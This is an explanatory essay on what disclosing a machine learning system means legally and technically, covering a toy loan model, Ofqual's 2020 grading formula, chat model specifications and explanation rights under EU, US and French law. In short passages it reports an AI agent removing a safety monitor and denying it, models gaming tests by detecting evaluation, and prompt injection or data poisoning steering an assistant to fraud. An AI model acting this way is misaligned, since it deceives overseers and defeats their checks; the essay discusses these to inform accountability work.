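# What it means legally and technically to disclose a machine learning algorithm

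## What there is to disclose, and to whom

Algorithmic disclosure is the practice of giving outsiders information about software that makes decisions or produces text. The outsider may be a rejected loan applicant, a regulator, a court's expert or the public. Legal scholars had been calling for more transparency in automated processing for twenty years when *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) reviewed the field, and it was still "far from obvious what form such transparency should take".

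Statutes, bills and court orders often call for disclosure of "the algorithm". In a machine learning system, meaning software whose decision rule is learned from data rather than written by a programmer, no single part corresponds to that phrase. The system has perhaps seven separable parts, more if it is a chatbot, and an outsider would learn very different things from each. Below, "artifact" means anything about a system that one party could hand to another, such as a file of code, a dataset, a table of test results or a written description.

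### How a lender gets a model

Suppose a lender wants software to decide on loan applications. Traditionally, someone who knows the business writes rules, such as refusing anyone who owes more than half a year's income, and a programmer types them into the source code, the human-readable text of the program. Reading the code may be slow, and experts miss things, but the rules are there. *Unbundling AI Openness*, by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, explains that access to source code could therefore stand in for openness as a whole for decades, because whoever had the code could inspect the program, change it and pass it on.

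In machine learning, the same information is spread over several places. The lender first chooses an objective, which is what the model should get right. That might be "predict which borrowers repay" or "reproduce what our loan officers decided", and the two can produce quite different models. The lender then collects training data, in this case tens of thousands of past applications and their outcomes. It also picks a learning algorithm, the procedure that adjusts a model until it fits the data. This is usually a published, general method; logistic regression, a common choice for loans, is in standard statistics textbooks. Engineers write training code, which loads and cleans the data, runs the learning algorithm and saves the resulting weights, the numbers inside the model that determine its outputs. The model is a formula with those weights filled in.

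A model of this sort only produces a score, so somebody also has to set a decision threshold, which a manager can change without retraining the model. The system also includes ordinary software: the form a clerk fills in, the code that turns the entries into numerical inputs for the model, and the program that prints the letter.

Computer scientists use the word "algorithm" for a well-defined series of steps. Kroll and colleagues quote the computer scientist Donald Knuth's test that someone with pencil and paper could in principle carry out each step exactly. The learning procedure, the scoring formula and the code that prints the letter all pass this test. Outside computer science, the word can have a broader meaning. The communications scholar Christian Sandvig, whom Kroll and colleagues also cite, uses it for the whole process by which people use a computer to do something, including how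 they market it. Kroll and colleagues use "algorithm" in the narrow sense and "computer system" for anything broader.

A legislator who requires lenders to disclose their algorithms needs to define "algorithm." Under one accepted definition, an algorithm is a general procedure, so a lender could fully comply by sending a textbook chapter on logistic regression.

### A loan model with three weights

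Here is about the smallest model that still shows the problem. Training has produced this formula:

score = 0.04 × income − 0.06 × debt − 0.8 × postcode flag

Income and debt are in thousands of euros. The flag is 1 for applicants from certain postcodes and 0 for everyone else, and the lender approves scores of 0.5 or more. An applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 10 in an unflagged postcode scores 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.0 and gets the loan. A neighbour with identical finances in a flagged postcode scores 0.2 and doesn't. The neighbour would need to earn 7,500 euros more to be approved, and 20,000 more to reach the same score.

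It may be that nobody at the lender decided on this. If the model was trained to reproduce past decisions, and loan officers had been turning down applicants from those streets for years, a negative weight on the flag improves the fit. *Beyond Algorithmic Disclosure for AI* (Yoo, 2024) describes a similar case, in which Amazon abandoned an AI recruiting tool because it reproduced the gender bias in the company's earlier hiring.

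An outsider could find the 0.8 in the weights, or in a written statement of the decision criteria if the statement gives numbers. The training code wouldn't reveal it. That code contains an instruction that amounts to "find the three numbers that best fit this file", and it would read the same if the postcode weight had come out as zero. Kroll and colleagues make the general point that a machine learning system's source code shows the learning method but not the rule that the method extracted from the data. Someone who may run the model can find the 0.8 without any file, by submitting the same applicant twice, once with each value of the flag, and subtracting one result from the other.

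A different fault could arise if the form at one of the lender's branches recorded debt in single euros rather than thousands. The model would then receive 10,000 instead of 10, so the debt term would be 0.06 × 10,000 = 600, and our first applicant would score −598.4 instead of 1.0. At that branch, someone earning 40,000 euros would fail for owing 19 euros.

The formula and weights are still correct, the training data may be too, and a tester who queries the model directly, with debts in thousands, will get the right answer every time. The error is visible in the code behind the branch's form and in the log of inputs the model received. A tester would also find it by submitting applications through the form. Kroll and colleagues describe this as one of the ordinary ways programs fail: they "make assumptions about the input data that are not always true".

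### What a chat assistant adds

A chat assistant has the same parts in different proportions. It has billions of weights, so no one can read the rule off them as one can with the loan formula. It also has much more surrounding software. The company that deploys it usually supplies a system prompt, a block of standing instructions in plain language that the model receives before the user's words. Filters screen inputs and outputs. The system may also have a retrieval store, a collection of documents it looks things up in, and tools that let the model send an email or make a payment. Nobel and colleagues observe that two models with the same training data and code can still behave differently because of such filters and safety layers.

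*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes a hypothetical failure that could have started in several parts of a system. A financial advice firm deploys an assistant built on another company's model. Over several weeks the assistant begins steering clients towards a fraudulent product, and it eventually triggers a transaction that nobody authorised. Someone may have poisoned the data used to fine-tune the model (train it further on a narrower dataset). The cause could also be a corrupted entry in the retrieval store, a prompt injection (text planted in material the model processes so that the model follows it as an instruction), a model update, or a weak permission check on the payment tool.

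Handing over the weights would not expose the corrupted entry, the planted text or the weak check. The firm investigating its own assistant doesn't have the weights anyway. It has the logs, the prompts and the retrieval store, and the model's provider holds the rest.

### Three kinds of fault

The unit mix-up is an implementation error, a fault in code or data handling that makes a system depart from its intended rule. Such errors can be lethal. Kroll and colleagues cite a medical radiation machine that was approved on the strength of its manufacturer's claims. A subtle software bug allowed unsafe doses, leading to six accidents and three deaths.

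The postcode flag is probably a performance error, meaning that the system runs as built but the rule is inaccurate or unfair. If the flag did predict default, people would disagree about whether it was a fault, and a law would have to set the standard. A rule can also become inaccurate when conditions change. Yoo mentions Zillow, whose algorithm-driven home-buying business failed at a cost of billions; some attribute the failure to the pandemic, which made the property market behave unlike the past. Better engineering does not reliably fix such errors. In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, a reply to Kroll and colleagues, Kim (2017) argues that technical tools alone cannot prevent discriminatory outcomes, because the causes of bias often lie in broader social processes rather than in the code. Proving that a lender applied the formula identically to every applicant would not get the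 neighbour a loan.

The distinction between these two faults is unclear when the intention behind the system is unclear. If the lender never wrote down how it meant to treat postcodes, there may be no fact about whether the 0.8 departs from the plan.

A misaligned model pursues aims or shows tendencies that its developers did not intend, and it may hide them. The concern is with large models that plan and act, since three weights and an addition can't be misaligned in any useful sense. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of the leading AI companies, groups errors from "pursuing the wrong goal" with errors from "an unreliable performance profile" as unintended behaviour. For disclosure, it seems better to keep them separate. An unreliable model will tend to do badly on a decent set of tests, and the developer can publish the score,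 but a model with the wrong goal might do very well on the same tests, particularly if it can detect that it is being tested.

The three can look alike from the outside. When a client of the advice firm sees an assistant recommend a bad product, the cause could be a corrupted database entry, a poorly trained model or a model with aims of its own.

### How far in a recipient can see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adapts software testers' terms for levels of access to AI. Black-box access is the ability only to send inputs to a system and see its outputs. Grey-box access adds limited information about the system's internals, such as the probabilities a language model assigns to possible next words. White-box access is full access to the model, including its weights, its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes on the way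 to an output) and the ability to fine-tune it and see what changes. Outside-the-box access covers what surrounds the model, such as training data, source code, documentation and the developer's own test results. A halfway arrangement, "de facto white-box" access, lets an auditor run any analysis on the model but not take a copy of the weights.

Under these definitions, an auditor could have all of a model's weights without having seen any of its training data. Others define white-box access differently. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) includes source code and the training procedure, though typically not the training data, while Dehghantanha and Homayoun include the training data as well. So a contract or regulation that grants only "white-box access" leaves unclear whether the auditor may see any of the training data. I think Casper and colleagues' definitions suit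 legal questions best, because a law can require disclosure of either the weights or the data without the other.

Black-box access is very nearly enough to recover the loan model's rule, even if the tester sees only "approved" or "refused". The tester can start with an applicant who has no debt and no flag, and raise the income until the answer changes, which happens at 12,500 euros. With the flag on, the answer changes at 32,500 euros, so a flagged applicant needs 20,000 euros more income. With the flag off and a debt of 10,000 euros, it changes at 27,500 euros, so each 1,000 euros of debt cancels 1,500 euros of income. From these three thresholds, the tester can work out the whole rule, up to a choice of scale.

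Casper and colleagues point out that language models have far too many possible inputs to test them all, so evaluators have to guess which ones are worth trying. A developer who knows the tests in advance can adjust the outputs on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access as the minimum an auditor should have, because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system under audit. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' argument that rigorous audits need more than black-box access. Experiments have to show how much more auditors find in practice with the additional access.

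### What a duty to disclose has to settle

Much of the older debate was about transparency itself. Pasquale (2015), in *The Black Box Society*, attacked the secrecy of powerful firms and demanded transparency as a first step towards making them accountable. Jenna Burrell, in a 2016 article on opacity in machine learning, distinguished deliberate secrecy from two obstacles that remain after disclosure: most people can't read code, and large models work in ways that don't match human reasoning. Ananny and Crawford, in *Seeing without knowing*, doubted that seeing inside a system means knowing how it works or being able to govern it. Kroll and colleagues preferred that designers build in, from the start, a way to prove that each decision followed the announced rules.

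These papers disagree less than it appears, because they discuss disclosing different artifacts to different readers. Anyone drafting a disclosure duty has to specify the artifact, the reader, how much detail the disclosure must contain, when it must happen, and what proof must come with it.

What to disclose and whom to disclose it to are separate choices. The same source code can go on a public website or to one expert in a locked room. The refused neighbour would struggle to discover the postcode rule, since a score of 0.2 means little without the 1.0 from across the boundary; Kroll and colleagues note that one can only examine a property like non-discrimination across many individuals. A regulator with the lender's full records could find the rule in an afternoon. The public may be the wrong audience for rules that people would exploit, such as the criteria for choosing which tax returns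 to audit. Brundage and colleagues think public transparency alone cannot justify trust in the most capable AI systems, because many of the details that matter are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They propose that independent auditors see the confidential material and publish conclusions. Several of these researchers work at organisations that assess AI models, so they have a stake in the proposal, though other industries rely on auditors in much the same way.

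A disclosure's usefulness can depend on its level of detail. "We take your address into account" and "−0.8 if you live here" both describe the postcode rule, but only the second gives the number needed to work out that the postcode flag decided the case.

Timing matters because systems change and evidence is lost. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, as the company adjusts the model or the software around it. The problem is worse after an incident. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list evidence that exists only briefly and that companies rarely save, including the full text available to the model when it acted.

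The last thing to disclose is proof that the published algorithm is the one in use. The lender could publish a formula without the postcode term and keep using the one that includes it. Kroll and colleagues observe that even when a rule is public, people can still wonder whether it was applied in their own case. They say that checking requires the source code, the input data and the full operating environment, since other software on the same machine can alter what a program does. Without all of these, even logs of the program's run guarantee nothing. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies, and in January 2026 they judged the top two not yet feasible. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level.

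## Publishing the decision criteria

A criteria disclosure states, in words or formulas, which factors a system uses and how much each one counts. For the toy loan model, a complete disclosure would be one line of arithmetic and a threshold. Most laws require less, and the weakest form of disclosure contains no criteria.

### From a notice to a formula

New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act took effect in November 2025, after a federal judge dismissed a retailers' challenge. It only requires sellers who use a customer's personal data to set an individual price to state next to that price, "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". Shoppers can see which prices were set this way, but not which data the seller used or whether the data raised or lowered the price.

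Some governments keep public registers of the algorithms they use. The British government requires its central departments to publish records under an Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, describing what each tool is for, what data it uses and how officials use the output. The Netherlands launched a similar register in 2022. Registers are useful mainly because people can't ask for the criteria of a system they don't know exists. Entries explain in free text how a tool reaches its output, so the explanation may be anything from a formula to a vague sentence.

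Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to set out in their terms and conditions "the main parameters used in their recommender systems", the software that picks what each user sees. They must give at least the most significant criteria and "the reasons for the relative importance of those parameters". Article 5 of the older platform-to-business regulation entitles traders who sell through marketplaces, and owners of websites that search engines rank, to similar information. Neither article requires numbers. A video site could comply by writing that it gives viewing time the most weight because viewing time best predicts what people enjoy.

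Article 5 also states that providers shall "not be required to disclose algorithms", or any information that would be reasonably certain to let people deceive or harm consumers by manipulating search results. The EU legislature thus distinguished the main parameters from the algorithm and required providers to disclose only the parameters. The worry about manipulation may be overstated for the main parameters. Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Transparency as a Principal-Agent Problem* that lawmakers can require firms to reveal the features a decision rule uses without enabling gaming. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed repealing the platform-to-business regulation, largely because newer laws overlap with it.

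France requires more. Since 2018, its code on relations between the public and the administration has required all but the smallest public bodies to publish online the rules that define their main algorithmic processing, when individual decisions are based on it. "Rules" is a stronger word than "parameters". It fits a housing benefit calculator, whose rules officials wrote before anyone programmed them, much better than it fits a model that learned its rule from data.

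Employers can be legally required to give their staff this kind of information. *El principio de transparencia algorítmica en el Derecho público español* (Bonnet Parejo, 2025) describes a Spanish judgment of July 2025 that obliges the company Foundever to inform workers' representatives about the algorithms that organise shifts and breaks.

### The 2020 exam grades

The strongest form is a full formula with its weightings. The best-known example comes from England, where in March 2020 the government cancelled that summer's school exams because of the pandemic. The exam regulator, Ofqual, asked teachers to submit the grade each pupil would most likely have achieved and to rank the pupils in each subject. According to Ofqual's *Executive summary* (2020), using these grades unchanged would have raised the share of A* grades at A level, the exams that decide most university places, from 7.7%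 to 13.9%. Some schools had also graded more generously than others. Ofqual therefore kept the rankings but, except in small classes, replaced the grades with predictions based on each school's record.

The full method is in Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020). For each school, subject and grade, the core formula amounts to:

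share this year = share in past years + r × (expected share now − expected share then)

Each share is the percentage of pupils who get at least that grade. The expected shares come from a national table of how pupils with similar earlier exam results usually do, so the bracket is positive when this year's class has better earlier results than previous classes. The factor r, between 0 and 1, shrinks the correction at schools where many pupils have no earlier results on file.

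In Ofqual's worked example, 6.7% of a school's past entrants got an A*. The expected share has risen from 5.2% to 6.5% and r is 0.89, so the prediction is 6.7 + 0.89 × 1.3, or about 7.9%. The school has 35 pupils this year, and 7.9% of 35 is closest to 3, so the top three in the ranking get an A*. The formula also predicts that 96.9% will pass, or 34 pupils, so the pupil ranked 35th gets a U (a fail), whatever grade the teacher submitted. A last step adjusted the grade boundaries nationally, which could change the grades of pupils close to a boundary.

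Anyone with the formula could test it on awkward cases. For example, a school might have 30 pupils in a subject, no A* in recent years and, this year, one exceptional pupil in an otherwise typical class. In Ofqual's example table, 36.1% of pupils whose earlier results were in the top tenth get an A*. One such pupil raises the school's predicted share of A*s to about 1.2%, or roughly a third of one A*, which the method rounds to zero.

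Ofqual used a different rule for small classes. It measured class size by the harmonic mean of that year's entry and the total past entry, an average that falls closer to the smaller number. The teachers' grades stood if this figure was below 5 and had no weight if it was above 15. In between, the method blended them with the calculated grades. For example, a class of 5 at a school with 20 past entrants has a harmonic mean of 8, so the teachers' grades got 70% of the weight.

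Ofqual had a decent reason for this, since no statistical model can reliably predict the results of a handful of pupils. It also foresaw that small classes would gain from their teachers' optimism, but accepted this because the alternative was to mark larger classes down to compensate. The effect was large in some subjects. In Latin, which few schools teach to large groups, the share of grades at A or above was 19.7 percentage points higher than the statistical prediction, compared with 0.4 points in mathematics.

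The method lowered 39.1% of the 718,276 A-level grades that teachers submitted: 35.6% by one grade, 3.3% by two and 0.2% by three or more. It raised about 2%. Compared with 2019, the share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points at independent (fee-paying) schools and by 0.3 percentage points at sixth-form and further education colleges. Independent schools tend to have smaller classes, which probably explains much of the gap, though Ofqual notes that changes differ between types of school in any year.

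Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) dates the publication of the method to 13 August 2020, the day pupils received their A-level results. The policy was abandoned after four days of protest. A notice in Ofqual's *Letter to Heads of Centre* (2020) dates the decision to award teachers' grades to 17 August, and pupils received the higher of their two grades.

It's hard to say how much the published formula contributed to this, since about 280,000 lowered grades would have caused an uproar anyway. The basic objection also predated the formula. Schools Week's *John Dickens* (2021), a freedom of information release, includes an email, apparently sent before the results, whose writer warned that pupils would be judged on their school's past attainment and that improving schools would lose out. The writer cited Ofqual's statement that it would draw on each school's historical results.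 One sentence about a main parameter was therefore enough to predict one of the unfair outcomes, but working out how much a particular small class stood to gain requires the thresholds of 5 and 15.

Ofqual maintained that its checks showed no bias between social groups. Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) reports that adjustments were similar across socio-economic groups overall, but at A and A* the reductions were larger for better-off pupils, and at lower grades the pattern reversed. Ofqual may well be right, but comparing group averages can't show whether the method was unfair to an exceptional pupil at a school with a poor record. Ofqual also described the method's accuracy as comparable to that of normal marking, but only "when assuming that the rank orders submitted by centres are correct".

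If this was an error, it was a performance error. Ofqual described the high results in subjects with many small classes as "indicative of the standardisation approach operating as intended". The formula was much less useful for finding implementation errors. A careful reader can find a mistake in the worked example, which gives the school's past share of grades at A or above as 19.1% in one place and 19.7% in another (the pupils' grades come out the same either way). But checking whether the exam boards' software followed the formula would have required the code or the data.

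### When the rule is learned

People at Ofqual chose every term in their formula and could give a reason for each. In a learned model, training determines how the inputs combine, so an accurate list of inputs can leave out most of what shapes the decision.

A list of main parameters can omit interactions, where the effect of one input depends on another. Suppose a lender's model refuses self-employed applicants who have missed a payment but ignores missed payments by everyone else. "Payment history and employment status" would be an accurate list of its main parameters, but it would not tell self-employed applicants that a missed payment leads to refusal. Twenty inputs make 190 possible pairs and 1,140 possible triples, and a large model may rely on any of them.

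A published list of criteria can also fail to show that an input is a proxy for something not on the list. A bank could truthfully state that its model never receives an applicant's ethnicity, even though the model uses the applicant's postcode, which supplies much of the same information. To detect this, a reader would need to know the ethnic makeup of each postcode and how the model treats applicants who live there.

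Even "relative importance" can be ambiguous. If two inputs nearly always rise and fall together, as income and rent might, training can put the weight on either one with hardly any change in the predictions. Income could then matter more in one model and rent in another, even if the two models are equally accurate. On a social media feed, a main parameter is often itself a prediction, such as how likely the user is to comment on a post. Another model makes that prediction from many signals, so naming the parameter does not reveal which signals the prediction depends on. Article 27 probably does not oblige the platform to disclose them.

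### Behaviour specifications for chat models

For a chat model, even a list of inputs is useless, because the input is whatever the user types. The closest equivalent to published criteria is a behaviour specification, a document in which the developer states in ordinary language how the model should act. OpenAI calls its version the Model Spec and revised it on 29 October 2026. The announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, defines the spec as "our public description of how we want our models to behave".

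Ofqual's formula produced the grades, but the Model Spec only states what OpenAI is aiming for in training. It can match OpenAI's intentions exactly and still be wrong about what the model does.

The revised Spec rests on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with the previous version and found the absolute prohibitions and the order of authority between OpenAI, developers and users essentially unchanged. However, users can now override an instruction to control and communicate the side effects of actions, which used to be at the level that only OpenAI can set. Outsiders can spot such changes because OpenAI publishes dated versions. Mowshowitz also complains that the five values often conflict, and that many of the new examples are too obvious to show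 what the model should do in a hard case. A list of main parameters without weightings has much the same weakness.

A specification still helps detect misalignment, because calling a tendency unintended requires some record of what the developer intended. Finding the tendency takes testing, or watching the model in use. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI concedes its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new text. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

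Two studies by outside researchers have measured how far models depart from their developers' published specifications. *SpecEval* (2025) automatically turned the specifications of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google into 2,360 test prompts, ran them on 16 models, and used language models to grade the replies. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, averaging 84% on the company's own document, Claude's Constitution. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 79% and did worse on some rules, including those against political manipulation.

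Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, tested rules from the December 2025 Model Spec and from Claude's Constitution. They wrote four prompts for each rule, ranging from a plain request to adversarial pressure. OpenAI's GPT-4o broke the Spec's hard constraints (rules worded with "must" or similar) on 58 of 160 prompts, or 36%. Two Claude models broke the hard constraints in Claude's Constitution on 0 of 88 and 3 of 87 prompts.

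The 36% is a rough figure. When Rhodes and Singer had other language models regrade a sample of the answers, the figure for GPT-4o ranged from 22.5% to 42.5%. Their method also tends to strip the qualifications from a rule, which inflates the number of violations. GPT-4o was sixteen months older than the version of the Spec they tested it against, so part of the gap may be due to changes in what OpenAI wanted. Age doesn't explain all of it, though. GPT-5.5, which came out after that version, broke 32% of the hard constraints on a smaller set of prompts, compared with 41.5% for GPT-4o. The two Claude models broke 22% and 23% on the same set, so they followed OpenAI's rules better than OpenAI's own models did. All these models are now some way behind the current ones, and neither study covers the October 2026 text.

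Rhodes and Singer also counted how many obligations in each kind of document a chatbot could keep or break in a single reply. The share was 68% in the developers' specifications, 25% in financial conduct rules, and 32% in AI transparency statutes, which mostly impose duties on companies. Outsiders who want criteria for testing a chat model will therefore find more of them in the developer's own document than in the law. But some of the most serious criteria are hard to test. Rhodes and Singer left out 88 rules, nearly all from the developers' specifications, because testing them would have meant asking for content that the providers' terms of use prohibit.

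## Explaining a decision to the person it affects

Published criteria are the same for everyone, but an explanation of why a system reached a particular result for one person has to combine the rule with that person's data. A pupil who read Ofqual's formula in August 2020 couldn't work out why her grade had dropped unless she also knew her rank, the size of her class and her school's past results. Conversely, a borrower can get a full explanation of why she was refused a loan and learn almost nothing about how the lender treats other people.

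### A phone contract in Vienna

The leading European case began when a mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to an Austrian woman, called CK in the court papers. The operator refused because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her a poor risk. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". The phrase comes from Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 15 lets people ask what data an organisation holds on them and what it does with that data. A credit agency can owe this information even when another company refuses the customer. In a 2023 case about the German agency Schufa, the EU Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient draws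 strongly on it.

Dun & Bradstreet pleaded trade secrecy and lost in 2019. It had told CK her score, and that certain socio-demographic data had been "given equal weighting". The information she received showed very good credit standing, which is hard to reconcile with a refusal over €10 a month. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the 2019 judgment, decided that the agency had done enough, although the agency had told her nothing new since the judgment.

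CK sued again, and the Vienna administrative court asked an expert what the agency would have to hand over. The expert listed four things:

- the data about CK that went into each factor
- the mathematical formula
- the value she received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data earn the same value

The expert also wanted a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the answers. The Vienna court then asked the EU Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR requires.

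The GDPR lets people contest solely automated decisions that seriously affect them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU reasoned that people can't contest such a decision without understanding the reasons for it. It concluded that Article 15 gives them "a genuine right to an explanation" of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. Scholars had argued for years over whether the GDPR contained such a right.

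The Court then held that a company does not meet this duty by merely handing over "a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm", or by describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company must enable the person to understand which of her data it used, however complex the system is. The Court suggested that a national court could accept an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result. The Court also required Dun & Bradstreet to explain the gap between the good score it had reported and the result that lost CK the contract.

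A plain-language account is easier to read than the expert's list but harder to check, so CK would have to take it on trust. With the formula and her factor values, she could have recomputed the score, or had someone do it, and caught a false statement. The ruling doesn't stop a company from adding the formula, and for the toy loan model one line of arithmetic might be the clearest explanation. But a company that wants to keep its formula private now has a decent argument that the customer wouldn't understand it.

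The Court held that a company that thinks an explanation would expose a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Member states can't fix the outcome in advance, so the Court rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

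The EU is revising the GDPR as part of its "digital omnibus", a package meant to simplify digital rules. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the European Commission's proposal would replace the prohibition on solely automated decisions, which has limited exceptions, with a conditional permission. In March 2026, a first compromise text among the member states dropped several of the GDPR and ePrivacy changes that EDRi considered most dangerous, but *The Digital Omnibus* (EDRi, 2026) warned that some remaining amendments could still weaken safeguards. The member states agreed on their position on 21 October 2026, and *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the European Parliament should have its own by February, after which the two sides will negotiate. Until they finish, the 2025 ruling applies to the existing text.

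Another proposal would let companies refuse an access request, or charge for it, if the person was abusing GDPR rights for purposes other than data protection, according to a summary on the legal news site Mondaq. People ask for an explanation of a decision through an access request, so companies might use this rule against someone gathering evidence for a discrimination claim.

### Reasons in American, EU and French law

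Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, Regulation B, require them to state the specific principal reasons, either in the refusal letter or on request. A lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. According to the official commentary on Regulation B, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, and the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against them, so "length of residence" is enough. The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires a lender that relied on a credit score to disclose the score and the key factors that lowered it, normally up to four.

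The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, published guidance in 2022 stating that lenders aren't exempt from giving reasons when their algorithm is too complex to explain. In 2023 it added that they can't tick the nearest item on its sample form if the real reason is something else. The Bureau withdrew both documents in May 2025, along with dozens of others. The withdrawal left the statute and Regulation B in place, so lenders must still give specific reasons, but they no longer have the Bureau's guidance on how that requirement applies to machine learning.

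The EU's AI Act has its own right to an explanation, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 86*. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from a listed high-risk system, such as one for credit scoring or recruitment, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. A person who considers the effect harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 applies only where no other EU law already gives this right. *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper by the European consumer organisation BEUC, takes this to mean that the GDPR right comes first. That leaves Article 86 mainly with decisions in which a person uses a system's output but makes the decision themselves.

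It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. Holistic AI's *Article 113*, a consolidated copy of that provision, sets a general start date of 2 August 2026 and makes no exception for Article 86. But an amendment in July 2026 delayed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, and A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the listed systems. A lender could therefore argue that no system is legally high-risk before then. The amending regulation, on EUR-Lex, also exempts high-risk systems already on the market by that date unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Under a literal reading, a private lender could launch a credit model before that date, make no significant design changes and never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

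Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required organisations to give the principal reasons for an adverse decision, but the state repealed it before it took effect. Its narrower replacement covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions. CFO Dive reports that employers must describe the tool's role, among other disclosures, within 30 days of an adverse outcome. A description such as "the score was one of three things the manager considered" could fall well short of a reason. Much depends on rules clarifying the disclosures, which Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act* says the state's attorney general must adopt by 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) notes that the law takes effect the same day, unless a challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI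 delays it.

French law sets the most exact duty, but only for public bodies. The legal code that requires them to publish their algorithmic rules also lets a person ask how an algorithm contributed to a decision about them. The agency must state how far and in what way the algorithm contributed, which data it processed and where they came from, and what operations it performed. The agency must also give the parameters and, where there are any, their weightings, as applied to that person's situation. If a French public body ran the toy loan model, the refused neighbour could obtain the 0.8 on request, unless a legally protected secret prevented disclosure.

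France's Constitutional Council went further in June 2018, when it reviewed a law allowing agencies to take some decisions by algorithm alone. The Council held that an agency must control the processing and any changes to it, so that the agency can explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how it handled their case. An agency therefore can't base a decision solely on an algorithm that may revise its own rules without the agency's control and approval. It can still use machine learning, for example by training a model, testing it and then freezing it so that it can't revise its own rules. The duty to explain "in detail" may be the stricter limit, because few officials could give such an explanation for a model with thousands of interacting weights.

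The Council was also stricter about secrets than the EU Court. If an agency can't reveal how an algorithm works without breaching a protected secret, it is not allowed to let that algorithm decide alone.

### Working out what would have changed the result

The EU Court's suggestion about different data describes a counterfactual explanation, which states how the person would have had to differ for the result to change. In 2017, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed using these explanations for automated decisions. With only black-box access to the model, a program can search for an imaginary applicant whom the model would approve and who differs as little as possible from the real one.

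The refused neighbour in the toy loan model, with an income of 40,000 euros and a debt of 10,000, scored 0.2, which is 0.3 below the threshold of 0.5. Each 1,000 euros of debt lowers the score by 0.06, so owing 5,000 euros less would have raised it to the threshold. The lender could therefore write: "You would have got this loan if you had owed 5,000 euros less."

That is true, and it's useful to someone who wants to reapply. But the neighbour would also have got the loan by earning 7,500 euros more, by earning 3,000 more and owing 3,000 less, or by living across the postcode boundary. Which change is smallest depends on how they are measured. In euros, it is the change in debt. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by how much that factor typically varies between people. If incomes typically vary by 10,000 euros and debts by 4,000, the income change comes to 0.75 and the debt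 change to 1.25, so the income change is now smaller.

The lender can choose which factors to mention, and leaving out the postcode is defensible because advice is more helpful when it covers only things people can change. It could send every refused applicant in the flagged postcodes a truthful letter about debt or income without revealing the postcode rule.

### Dividing the result among the inputs

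The other main method, feature attribution, gives each input a share of the result. For a formula that adds up points, this means comparing the applicant's points on each factor with those of a reference group. Regulation B's commentary accepts two such methods for choosing which reasons to give. A lender can rank factors by how far the applicant's points fall below the average for all applicants, or below the average for those who only just passed.

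The two can disagree even on the toy model. Suppose that the average applicant earns 50,000 euros and owes 8,000, and that one in five lives in a flagged postcode. Suppose also that eight people only just passed, all owing 10,000 euros. Seven of them live in flagged postcodes and earn 47,500 euros, and the eighth lives elsewhere and earns 27,500. The refused neighbour's shortfalls are then:

| Factor | Points below the average applicant | Points below those who just passed |
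|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Debt | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Postcode | 0.64 | 0.10 |

The main reason for the refusal is the postcode under the first method but income under the second, because nearly everyone close to the threshold has the same postcode penalty. A lender using three factors could mention them all in a letter, but one using hundreds has to leave most of them out.

Models in which the inputs interact need more elaborate methods. LIME, from 2016, makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant's data, runs the model on them and fits a simple additive formula to the predictions. SHAP, from 2017, reveals the applicant's inputs one at a time, filling in the rest from other people's data, and records how the prediction changes. It averages each input's effect over all possible orders, or estimates that average when there are too many orders to try. On the toy model, with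 all applicants as the reference group, SHAP gives the numbers in the first column of the table, with minus signs.

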